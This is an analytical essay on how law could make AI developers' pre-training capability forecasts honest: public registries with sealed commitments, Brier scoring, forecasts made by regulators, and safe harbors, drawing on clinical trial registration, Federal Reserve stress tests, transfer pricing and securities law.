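SB 1047 required a developer to give the basis for its forecast, but did not specify what a good basis should contain. A more detailed proposal, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and forecasts, and to defend them before outside experts. A developer could withhold details that might help an attacker. If its tests revealed too much danger, or the experts found its reasons inadequate, it would have to stop development.

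Under their safety plans, developers generally work out which lesser abilities should appear before a dangerous one, test their current models for those abilities, and stop or add precautions if they find them. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions that a developer must make to apply this method to future models.

| Assumption | Could a developer justify it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant way a future model could cause harm | Not yet for misuse by people; not feasible for models acting on their own |
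| The test tasks are a good measure of the warning signs | Possibly for misuse; unclear for models acting on their own |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the warning signs | Not rigorously |
| Testers can bring out everything the model is able to do | Possibly for misuse; unclear for models acting on their own |
| The warning signs appear early enough for the developer to stop | No |
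| The developer tracks everything that makes new models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| The resulting forecasts are accurate | No track record existed |

A list like this would help separate careless forecasts from unlucky ones. Suppose a developer had forecast that a model like Mythos Preview would be weak at hacking because its training plan included no security tasks. That forecast would have depended on the third assumption, that a model needs security training to become a strong hacker. If the developer had been required to write this assumption down, a reviewer could have challenged it before training began. If no reviewer had objected, the developer would have had good evidence that its mistake was reasonable.

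The difficulty is how much the proposal would prohibit. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability", but they also judged that several of those assumptions could not be justified at all. Applied strictly in 2024, the rule would have stopped work on any model that regulators considered high-risk. A milder version could copy SB 1047 and let a developer with weak justifications continue if it takes the full precautions.

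Either version would be easier to apply if developers had a record of accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers will build one in time, because models may become dangerous within a few generations.

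## The case for publishing forecasts and scoring them later

A legislature could create the missing track record by requiring developers to file a forecast before each large training run, then publishing the forecasts and scoring them against test results. No developer would pay a fine for an honest forecast that proved wrong. The main reason to start this way is that legislators don't yet know how large an error to expect from a careful developer. Barnett and Thiergart quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the prediction of a model's abilities a "fun guessing game." A few years of scores would show how accurate the forecasts are, and a legislature could then decide whether penalties make sense.

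Filing a forecast would add only a small fraction to the cost of a training run. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies voluntarily made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A company that keeps these commitments should already have predicted whether its next model will approach a risk threshold, so it would only need to file that prediction. Belfield also expects benefits long before anyone scores the forecast, because testers and governments can prepare for a model they know is coming.

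In the earlier example of 100 runs, a registry would list all 13 misses without fining the developers behind the nine innocent ones. But the developer of the example run would still save $30 million by declaring 19% and would risk only a poor score months later.

Publishing forecasts would give outsiders some chance of spotting an implausible one before training began. Belfield suggests comparing a capability forecast with the planned compute, dataset size and training time, which should be roughly in proportion to it. A developer that forecast a mediocre model from a record-breaking training run would face questions. In California, SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably also cover published forecasts of catastrophic risk.

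### Filing and sealing a forecast

Before training starts, the developer would file a question, a probability, the resolution criteria and the name of the organisation that will run the tests. This would prevent the developer from redefining the question after seeing the results.

Belfield acknowledges that a published forecast could give rivals insight into a model's performance and the developer's costs. A government registry could keep the forecast confidential until the model's release, but a developer might not trust the registry to do so.

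A developer that wants to hide its forecast from rivals until the model comes out could use a cryptographic commitment. It adds a long string of random characters to the file containing its forecast and runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code. It publishes only the code. When the model comes out, the developer releases the file, and anyone can run it through the same formula to check that the codes match. Changing one digit of the forecast would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same one. The random characters stop a rival from running the formula on every forecast from 0% to 100% to see which one matches.

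A commitment proves that a forecast existed by a certain date, but a developer could still commit to ten different forecasts and later reveal only the best one, or reveal nothing after a bad miss. The registry would have to accept only one commitment per run, set a date for opening it, and give the worst possible score to a developer that refuses. Secrecy also loses some of the benefits of publication, since nobody can prepare for a forecast they can't read. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to send the full forecast to the government immediately and publish only the commitment.

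### Deciding what counts as the outcome

The same model can pass or fail a test depending on how testers use it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, notes that tools, prompting, supporting software and further training can significantly raise a model's measured ability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, adds that a new version of a benchmark can change its scale. Only seven systems appeared in both the audit's table of computing resources and its table of capabilities. The audit proposes making the measurement method part of the forecast.

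For the example run, the filing could settle the main choices like this:

| Choice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | The most capable version anyone at the company has used, without the training and filters that make it refuse requests |
| Tools | Everything the developer's own staff can connect to it, with a fixed computing budget per attempt |
| Date of testing | Within 90 days of the end of training, and again a year later |
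| Tester | An independent laboratory or government institute, with a set amount of time and staff |
| Unclear results | Three outside experts vote without seeing the forecast |
| Cancelled run | No score, but the filing stays on the public list |

The rule on versions has to cover models that only employees use. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it, and a thief could have stolen it during that time. A rule that covered only the public version would also let a developer improve its score by releasing a weaker version.

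Two test dates are better than one because developers keep improving a model after its main training run. The developer would give a separate probability for each date. With only one probability, a forecast that was right in March could look wrong by December, when the model has better tools and more post-training.

The tester should be independent because a developer that has forecast a 10% chance of a capability has a reason not to test for it thoroughly. Even independent testers will struggle with vague thresholds, as Anthropic did with CB-1. A vote would at least produce an answer, and the registry could publish the vote count so that readers know which outcomes were close.

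### Scoring the example run

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The developer of the example run believes the chance of crossing is 40%. If that belief is correct, its possible scores are as follows:

| Declared chance | Score if the model crosses | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
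|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The expected score weights the two outcomes by their true chances. For the honest forecast it is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, and for the 10% forecast it is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the developer declares *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The developer can't change the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is zero only if the developer declares the true chance. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

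The formula also shows that the most tempting lie carries only a small penalty. Declaring 19% is enough to avoid the safeguards, and it worsens the expected score by 0.04. The model also has a 60% chance of staying below the threshold, and if it does, the understated forecast scores better than the honest one would have.

Raw scores are also a poor way to compare companies. A developer of weak models that correctly declares a 1% chance each time can expect a score of about 0.01, while an equally honest developer at the frontier can expect 0.24. A registry could correct for this by inviting outsiders to forecast the same run and publishing how much better or worse the developer scored than they did.

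### Too few runs to judge a developer

Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% chance of crossing the threshold for each of five runs. Even if every forecast is honest and correct, two or more of the models will cross it about 8% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴), so a regulator that treated two crossings as proof of shading would wrongly accuse some honest developers. It would also miss many dishonest ones. If the true chance was 40% every time, there would still be a 34% chance of no more than one crossing. Credit rating agencies can publish records based on thousands of borrowers, but a frontier developer may need years to complete five comparable runs.

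Asking more questions about each training run would help distinguish inaccurate forecasts from bad luck. If a developer gave each of 50 independent outcomes a 10% chance and those forecasts were accurate, nine or more would occur only about 6% of the time. Nine or more would almost certainly occur if the true chance of each were 40%.

Questions about the same model aren't independent, though. A model that beats expectations at coding will probably beat them at hacking too. If the results of ten questions about one training run have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent questions, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8. Fifty questions spread over five runs would carry about as much as nine independent questions. Forecasts of test scores would add some information, because a score shows how far off the forecast was.

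A developer could also answer 49 questions with no legal consequences honestly and distort only its answer to the one that could trigger a legal duty. Its overall record would still look excellent, so the registry would have to score forecasts near legal triggers separately. That brings back the problem of having too few forecasts to score.

Pooling the forecasts of several developers gives a larger sample. Suppose they forecast a 10% chance of a crossing for each of 20 runs in all. Five or more crossings would happen about 4% of the time if those forecasts were accurate, but about 95% of the time if the true chance were 40% for every run. Pooling can reveal that an industry as a whole understates its forecasts, but it is much worse at revealing a single offender. If one of four developers understates the chance by this much, the expected number of crossings rises only from 2 to 3.5, and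 four or more would happen 13% of the time even if every forecast were honest. The anonymous industry forecasts considered in the EU could not reveal a single offender.

### The precedent of clinical trials

Medical researchers have registered trials in a public US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, since it opened in 2000. They name the main outcome they will measure, so that they can't search the results for something that looks like success. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US law now requires researchers to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report results within a year of the trial's main completion date.

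*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) gives evidence that it matters to commit to a measure of success in advance. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered, only two did. Twelve of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, so researchers might have claimed success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

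Kaplan and Irvin caution that they can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Their data also give reason for doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the registry opened. Many of the researchers on those trials must therefore have registered after work was under way.

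Other comparisons found no such effect. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found no lower share of positive results among preregistered studies. Registration also does little good if nobody checks it. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with papers in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74% of late-stage trials.

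Many researchers have ignored the duty to report clinical trial results. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in data up to 2013, only 13.4% of trials had reported within a year of finishing. By September 2019, after tighter rules had taken effect, 1,722 of 4,209 trials (41%) had met the one-year deadline (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020, *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*). DeVito and colleagues judged compliance poor and no longer improving, and suspected that a lack of enforcement was the cause. The rules probably had some effect, but the two figures come from different samples.

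*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the fine for failing to report trial results on time at $14,724 per study per day, or more than $5 million for a year's delay. Yet by May 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, had sent only eight formal warnings and imposed no fines, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. The FDA sent two more letters in October, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. The agency estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting rules have no results in the database, and in March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

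TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, says the FDA rarely imposes penalties partly because of how the law is worded. Staff must spend a long time studying each trial's files to work out whether the duty to report results applies. A registry of AI forecasts could avoid this problem by covering every training run above a compute threshold. It would also have far fewer entries, so a missing forecast would be easy to notice.

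Clinical trial registration is a good precedent for fixing the question in advance. Researchers register what a trial will measure, but they don't have to state the probability that the drug will work, so registration offers no evidence on whether a public score would deter a developer from declaring a probability of 19% when it believes the probability is 40%.

### What developers and forecasters already do

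OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes a well-known early attempt to forecast a model's performance. The company used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text in OpenAI's own code. Before training ended, it also recorded a forecast of GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But it published these forecasts along with the finished model, so readers had to trust that it had made them in advance, which a cryptographic commitment would have proved, and that it had not left out any failures.

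OpenAI wrote at the time that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. But its 2026 governance framework contains no such forecasts.

Outside the companies, public surveys already follow much of this design. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs one each year with AI Digest. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that participants predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion before a closing date. The organisers take the median as the group's forecast and later rank participants on a public leaderboard. Eli, who wrote the explanation, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard after deciding how the questions had resolved and choosing the scoring method. A legal registry would need to be stricter and bar anyone from both forecasting and judging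 the results.

These surveys show that organisers can write questions about AI, collect answers and score them at modest cost. But their questions cover the state of the field at the end of a year, and most participants lack the private test results that make a developer's own forecast valuable. Organisers also can't compel a developer to take part.

### Making forecasts compulsory

Belfield lists expected capability among the things companies could share voluntarily, and would let them give sensitive details only to governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring companies to notify the government of large training runs. The government might later also require a risk assessment before each run, probably including evidence of the model's expected capabilities. The paper doesn't explain how to score that evidence.

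*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed compulsory scheme, which borrows from the way American regulators approve aircraft and drugs. Anyone planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would need permission from a new federal agency. In the application, the developer would have to predict the model's performance, for example on benchmarks, at several points during training, give a tolerance range for each prediction, and justify these figures. The agency would use them to decide how much security the run needs.

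The developer would then test snapshots of the model during training. If a result fell outside the tolerance range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions. If the new predictions were much higher, it would also have to strengthen its safeguards, and in extreme cases the agency could stop the run. Checking forecasts during training gives several results per run and can show that a forecast was too low while there is still time to protect the model.

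This scheme does more than keep a record, because even an honest miss could delay the developer by weeks. It also relies on tolerance ranges instead of scores, so a developer could protect itself by setting very wide ones. *Certified Safe* would allow wide ranges for unusually novel models and have the developer narrow them during training. The agency would have to decide at the outset how much uncertainty is reasonable, which is hard without the track record that a public registry would provide.

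## The case for having the regulator make the forecast

*Certified Safe* would still have the developer write the forecast, and the agency would only judge it. Having a regulator make the forecast would address the conflict of interest more directly. The developer in the example run saves $30 million by understating its forecast, but an official on a fixed salary would save nothing by doing so. This removes the main reason to understate the forecast, and nobody has to prove what the developer privately believed.

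If the regulator makes the forecast, the developer's legal duty is to report facts, such as the scores of its small test models, rather than to vouch for an opinion about a model that doesn't exist yet. It is easier to prove that a reported fact is false than that a forecast was insincere. A regulator can also learn things that no single developer knows. If one company's confidential results show that training on coding produces hacking skill, the regulator can raise its forecasts of hacking skill for every other company's next training run.

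Officials do have interests of their own. They don't pay for the precautions, but they take the blame if they fail to catch a dangerous model, so their forecasts may be too high. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may push officials to forecast lower.

### What the regulator would need to know

A regulator starts with much less evidence than the developer, because it has not seen the developer's experiments. Some of the evidence it lacks is public, and the law could require the developer to provide much of the rest.

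| Evidence | From public information | By legal demand | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Rough estimates from chip purchases and data centres | The planned figure, which companies renting out chips can confirm | Later changes of plan |
| Training data | Very little | Sources, amounts and samples | Data the developer has yet to buy or generate |
| Gains from better algorithms | An average rate for the industry | Test results for a new method | Whether the gain will hold at full scale |
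| Results from smaller models | Very little | Scores and experiment logs | Experiments that nobody ran |
| Earlier models' scores | Published results and the regulator's own tests | Unpublished scores, including those of models only staff use | Abilities that nobody thought to test |

A regulator could also run small experiments itself. A test model with one ten-thousandth of the example run's compute, like those behind OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, would cost about $50,000 in computing to train, so a regulator could afford dozens. But it would need the developer's code, data and training methods, along with staff who can use them. The experiments would also mostly show how well the full model will predict text, which wouldn't establish whether it could carry out a specific task such as hacking into a bank.

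Developers will still know more than the regulator, so the regulator's forecast would be honest but based on weaker evidence. Whether that is better than a possibly dishonest forecast based on better evidence depends on how the law uses the official forecast.

### Three ways to use an official forecast

In the simplest arrangement, the regulator's forecast replaces the developer's. Suppose the true chance of crossing the threshold is 40%, and the regulator's imprecise methods put it at 20% or more, enough to require safeguards, three times out of four. The developer then avoids the safeguards only one time in four, which cuts its average saving from $30 million to $7.5 million. But if the same imprecision leads the regulator to put one in ten harmless models at 20% or more, developers of harmless models pay an average of $3 million per run for safeguards they don't need.

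Replacing the developer's forecast with the regulator's discards what an honest developer knows. If the regulator says 15% and the developer believes 40%, the safeguards don't apply, and the developer has no reason to disclose its higher estimate. A legislature could instead treat the official forecast as a floor, so that the higher of the two numbers counts. An honest developer would then declare 40% and take the precautions. But the honest developer would pay $30 million while a rival that declared 19% would pay nothing, so developers could still save money by understating their forecasts whenever the regulator's number is too low.

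Under a third arrangement, if the developer's and the regulator's forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 20% trigger, the developer has to explain why, with evidence, and the regulator then decides. The official forecast has no automatic effect, so it doesn't need to be nearly as accurate, and even a crude one can show which filings deserve a closer look. The explanation would also leave a dated record of what the developer knew. Both sides should file sealed forecasts at the same time. Otherwise, a developer that saw an official forecast of 15% would know it could safely declare 19%. The danger is that a company with hundreds of specialists will win most arguments with an agency that has a dozen.

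### How the Federal Reserve forecasts bank losses

The most developed precedent is the stress testing of large American banks by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed describes a severe hypothetical recession, including figures such as unemployment and house prices. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed and each bank then separately project the bank's revenue, expenses and losses over the next nine quarters to work out how far its capital, which absorbs losses, would shrink.

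In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum. The Fed's projection normally determines each bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold. A bank's own projection does not determine the buffer, so the test is close to the first arrangement, in which the official forecast replaces the private one.

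Early results from bank stress tests look like good evidence for having the regulator make the forecast. Hirtle and Kovner (2014), in *Comparing Bank and Supervisory Stress Testing Projections*, found that in 2013 the Fed projected about twice the losses that 18 banks did, and higher losses in every loan category. The projections differed most for ordinary mortgages and commercial property, where the Fed expected losses to rise considerably and the banks expected little or no increase. The gap had narrowed by 2015, according to *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Fox and Iyer, in *Optimistic Fed?*, report that it then reversed, with banks projecting larger losses than the Fed in 2016 and by an even wider margin in 2017.

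| Test | Banks | Fed's projected loss | Banks' projected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18 | $194 billion | About $96 billion |
| 2015 | 18 | About $200 billion | About $160 billion |
| 2017 (before tax) | 34 | $111 billion | $201 billion |

Banks sometimes gave gloomier forecasts than the Fed. Wells Fargo, for instance, projected a loss of $17.1 billion, while the Fed projected a gain of $4.8 billion. But the banks were more optimistic about total capital, which is closer to what regulators care about. They projected that their average ratio would bottom out at 14.8%, against the Fed's 13.8%, and Fox and Iyer found slightly smaller gaps in the same direction in the two previous tests. *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses* reports that in 2026 all 20 banks that disclosed their results projected lower loan losses than the Fed did.

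None of this shows whose forecasts were better. The two sides use different models and sometimes different definitions of a loss, and the hypothetical recession doesn't happen, so there are no actual losses to compare with the forecasts. One bank analyst told Fox and Iyer that "it's hard to know which ones are more accurate." An official AI forecast would be easier to check, because the developer usually builds the model and someone can test it. After a few years, a legislature could see whether the regulator or the developers had forecast better.

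The Fed can estimate banks' loan losses from a long record of defaults, because their loans resemble those that lenders have made for decades. An AI regulator would lack a comparable record for a frontier model, which is new by definition.

Private forecasters might also start copying the official forecast, which would remove the independent information they could add. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015) tested whether each bank's projections followed its own earlier figures or the Fed's. Banks mostly followed their own, although their revenue projections moved towards the Fed's. This is mildly reassuring, but the study covers only three years of tests. An AI developer would have more reason to copy if a matching forecast spared it from explaining itself.

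### Secret models and the changes of 2025 and 2026

For years the Fed kept important details of its models private so that banks couldn't adjust their business to suit them. The banks complained that they couldn't predict the models' results and so couldn't plan for them. In December 2024 their trade groups sued, and Banking Dive quotes their complaint that models "adopted in secret" produced "vacillating and unexplained" capital requirements.

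The Fed largely gave way. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it published its models and changes to them for comment. While it considered the replies, it left the 2026 models mostly as they were and froze the banks' buffers until 2027. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Fed will now invite comments on its scenarios and models every year. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

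Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, had set out his objections a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He also expected a "one-way ratchet", because banks would object to every assumption that raises their requirements and stay silent about those that lower them. By his account, the new models of credit, market and operational losses would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed's proposal said that a new revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model relied partly on the banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which would give them a reason to supply "rosier estimates".

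Barr's last point matters most for AI, because an independent forecaster can still depend on evidence from the company it is judging. A developer could run 20 small experiments and send the regulator only the 12 least alarming. The law would have to require complete experiment logs and punish omissions, and inspectors would need a way to check the logs against the computing power the developer used.

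AI developers, too, would have an incentive to game a published formula. If it gave most weight to pre-training compute, a developer could move computing into post-training and get a lower forecast for an equally capable model. A secret formula would avoid this, but a developer planning a run couldn't tell whether it would owe $30 million for safeguards. The regulator could instead publish each formula only after retiring it. That might be a tolerable compromise, since AI changes fast enough to limit what a developer could learn from an old formula.

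The Fed does face political pressure, but the evidence about its effect is mixed. Tarullo (2024), a former Fed governor, argued even before the latest reforms that the Fed had diluted a robust stress test into a routine and predictable one. Schneider, Strahan and Yang, in *Bank Stress Testing*, looked for signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. They found that the largest trading banks faced tougher tests than other banks, whereas capture should have led to gentler ones. An AI regulator would supervise only a handful of frontier developers, and each could complain directly to ministers.

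### What European officials can demand

The European Commission has some of the powers it would need to make its own forecasts. It can demand information under Article 91 and fine developers, and it can now also evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risk. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

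These powers are mainly for checking whether developers comply with the law. Officials could demand the results of small-scale experiments if those results bear on compliance. Before a model is trained, officials can evaluate only the developer's earlier models, but the results are still a useful starting point for a forecast.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the model's size, data, compute, test results and number of users. Officials can therefore impose their own judgement of a model's capability on a developer that disagrees, and the developer must wait six months before asking them to reconsider. This has a similar legal effect to an official forecast, but several of the criteria describe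 a finished model, so the judgement may come only after training.

Companies' past results are also hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that the AI Office still relies on developers' own definitions and criteria. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals to help as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, but if another developer counts refusals as failures, a trend drawn through both companies' scores will be misleading.

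Officials could learn much more from inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer for an extended period. One question for the workshop is whether evaluators should see training data and models that only staff use, and get advance notice of new training methods. Evaluators with that access would have most of what a forecaster needs, although the Commission wants them to assess risk and has not proposed that they forecast.

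### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who test frontier models, so they are the natural source of official forecasters. Most of their public work concerns models that already exist, though the British institute has also tracked trends across successive models, such as the length of the hacking tasks they can complete. Extending such a trend gives a forecast for a typical future model, but it leaves out whatever is new about a particular training run, as it would have with Mythos Preview.

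Neither institute has a public record of forecasting individual models before training, so there is no direct evidence on whether governments would do this well. Both also depend heavily on developers' goodwill, so they can't promise a forecast for every training run. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to embedded outside evaluators.

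Staffing would be a problem even with full access. Barr doubted that the Fed, despite years of experience in stress testing, had enough people to publish its models and answer comments every year. An AI regulator would cover fewer companies, perhaps with a few large runs at a time, but it would have to compete with developers for a small group of specialists.

### When the official forecast is wrong

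American regulators had tied capital requirements to a stress test once before, and Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) call the result "a spectacular failure". The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, recalls that their regulator took more than five years to get its models through public consultation and then never updated them. Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the rule was in force, up to June 2008. The government took them over that September, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

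An AI formula would go out of date faster. One fitted to models from a few years ago would give too little weight to post-training. Yet if the official forecast determines who pays $30 million, developers will demand consultation before each change, and their demand will be fair. For banks, Barr suggested no longer using the stress test to set binding requirements and raising ordinary capital requirements to compensate. The Fed could then revise its models quickly. The AI counterpart is the third arrangement, in which a gap between the two forecasts only prompts an explanation.

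A wrong official forecast also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Suppose the regulator gives the example run a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, the developer skips the safeguards, and a thief steals a model that turns out to be over the threshold. The developer will say it obeyed the law. The regulator is unlikely to pay damages either, since American law generally protects the federal government from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgement.

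A legislature could limit the damage by providing that a low official forecast lifts the duty to take early precautions but doesn't excuse a developer that withheld contrary evidence. If the company's own researchers had estimated 40% and it never told the regulator, it would remain liable. Investigators would again have to ask what the developer knew, but they would be looking for a document it had and failed to send.

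## The case for safe harbors

A safe harbor spares a developer from penalty if it meets stated conditions. It would settle much of the inquiry into a forecast before training starts, because the developer would keep proof on file that it had met those conditions. If the model turned out stronger than forecast, investigators would check the file instead of trying to reconstruct what everyone at the company had believed.

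The case for such a rule depends on how often honest forecasts fail. In the earlier example of 100 runs, nine of the 13 misses came from developers that had forecast honestly and accurately. Suppose the state fined every miss $50 million, the most that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation on the example run. A developer that correctly put the chance of crossing at 10% would face an expected fine of $5 million per run, and it could not reduce that by forecasting more carefully. Where forecasting is voluntary, as in the United States, such a fine would also discourage developers from disclosing forecasts.

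A safe harbor lists in advance the steps a developer must take. Without one, a court could judge afterwards whether the forecast was reasonable, as it would under SB 53's good-faith exception. By then the court would know that the model had crossed the threshold, and events tend to look foreseeable once they have happened. A safe harbor can also be stricter than SB 1047's good-faith error rule, which excused even careless developers if they reported their errors in time.

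A dishonest developer can also follow a procedure, so how well a safe harbor works depends largely on what the law requires. Some existing safe harbors protect people who used an approved method of estimating. Others let people skip the estimate and base their preparations on an objective proxy, such as last year's tax.

### Transfer pricing

An AI developer making a capability forecast is in much the same position as an American company that buys parts from its own subsidiary in a low-tax country. The more the company pays for the parts, the less profit it reports in the United States. American law requires an "arm's length" price, meaning one that two unrelated companies would have agreed on. No such sale took place, so the company has to estimate the price. It has better data than the IRS, and it pays less U.S. tax if the estimate is too high.

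If the IRS disagrees with the estimate, it recalculates the company's taxable income, collects the missing tax, and may add a penalty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions between persons described in section 482* (2002), the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the correction exceeds $5 million or 10% of the company's gross receipts, whichever is lower. It rises to 40% if the correction exceeds $20 million or 20% of receipts.

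Under the safe harbor in section 6662(e) of the tax code, a correction doesn't count towards the penalty if the company used a specific method from the regulations and used it reasonably (U.S. Code, 2011). The company must also have had documents explaining its calculation when it filed its tax return, and must hand them over within 30 days of a request.

To act "reasonably," the company must search for data, conclude that its method gives the most reliable estimate of all the methods the regulations list, and explain why it rejected the others. It must use the most current reliable data available before the end of the tax year. If comparable sales suggest a range of prices, an arbitrary choice at the extreme end of the range counts against it. The company may rely on an expert, even one of its own employees, but only if it told the expert everything relevant. It may also weigh the cost of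 finding more data against how much that data could change its tax.

One of the regulation's examples shows how much money proper documentation can save a company. The IRS raises the company's taxable income by $20 million, through two corrections of $9 million and one of $2 million. At a tax rate of 21%, the company owes $4.2 million in tax. It also faces a penalty of nearly $1.7 million, because the corrections total more than 20% of its $75 million in gross receipts. If it properly documented the two larger items, only the $2 million correction counts toward the penalty. That is too small to trigger it, so the company owes only the $4.2 million in tax.

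The feature most worth copying is that a company still owes the tax even when it avoids the penalty. When the Treasury issued these rules, it explained in the Federal Register (1996) that the IRS could still correct a company's income using a different analysis, but that a correction would not necessarily trigger the penalty. Similarly, an AI developer with good documentation could avoid a fine for an inaccurate forecast and still have to pay for the $30 million of safeguards once tests showed that the model needed them.

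Bloomberg Law's *Transfer Pricing and §6662 Penalties* (2023) reports that for much of the past three decades the IRS did not apply transfer pricing penalties as assertively as the law allowed. In 2018 the agency's advisory council observed that some companies' documentation might be inadequate, yet the IRS had not consistently imposed the penalty. Lax enforcement gives companies little reason to prepare careful documentation, though the IRS has begun to apply the penalties more assertively.

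### Companies' forecasts to investors

The other working model concerns real forecasts. Shareholders often sue companies whose predictions of sales or profits prove wrong. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, partly to discourage frivolous suits and encourage managers to say more about the future.

The U.S. Code gives a company two main ways to defeat a shareholder lawsuit over a forecast. The company can label the forecast as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ. The suit also fails if the shareholders can't prove that the executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading, and carelessness isn't enough. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the government can still bring a case.

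The law joins these two defences with "or", so on its plain wording, a company that attaches good enough warnings can escape liability for a forecast its executives knew to be false. An AI law that copied this would be nearly useless, because every developer would declare 10% and add that the model might prove more capable.

Courts have had to decide how specific the warnings must be. In *Asher v. Baxter*, a court held that it needed further evidence to judge a company's warnings unless they had identified the risk that came about. Some commentators feared that companies would stop forecasting to avoid expensive disputes over evidence, but the law firm Paul, Weiss later concluded that fears of the safe harbor's demise had not come true. If a court applied the *Asher* approach to Mythos Preview, it would ask whether the developer had warned that better coding skills might turn into hacking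 skills, which is more useful than asking whether it had issued any warning.

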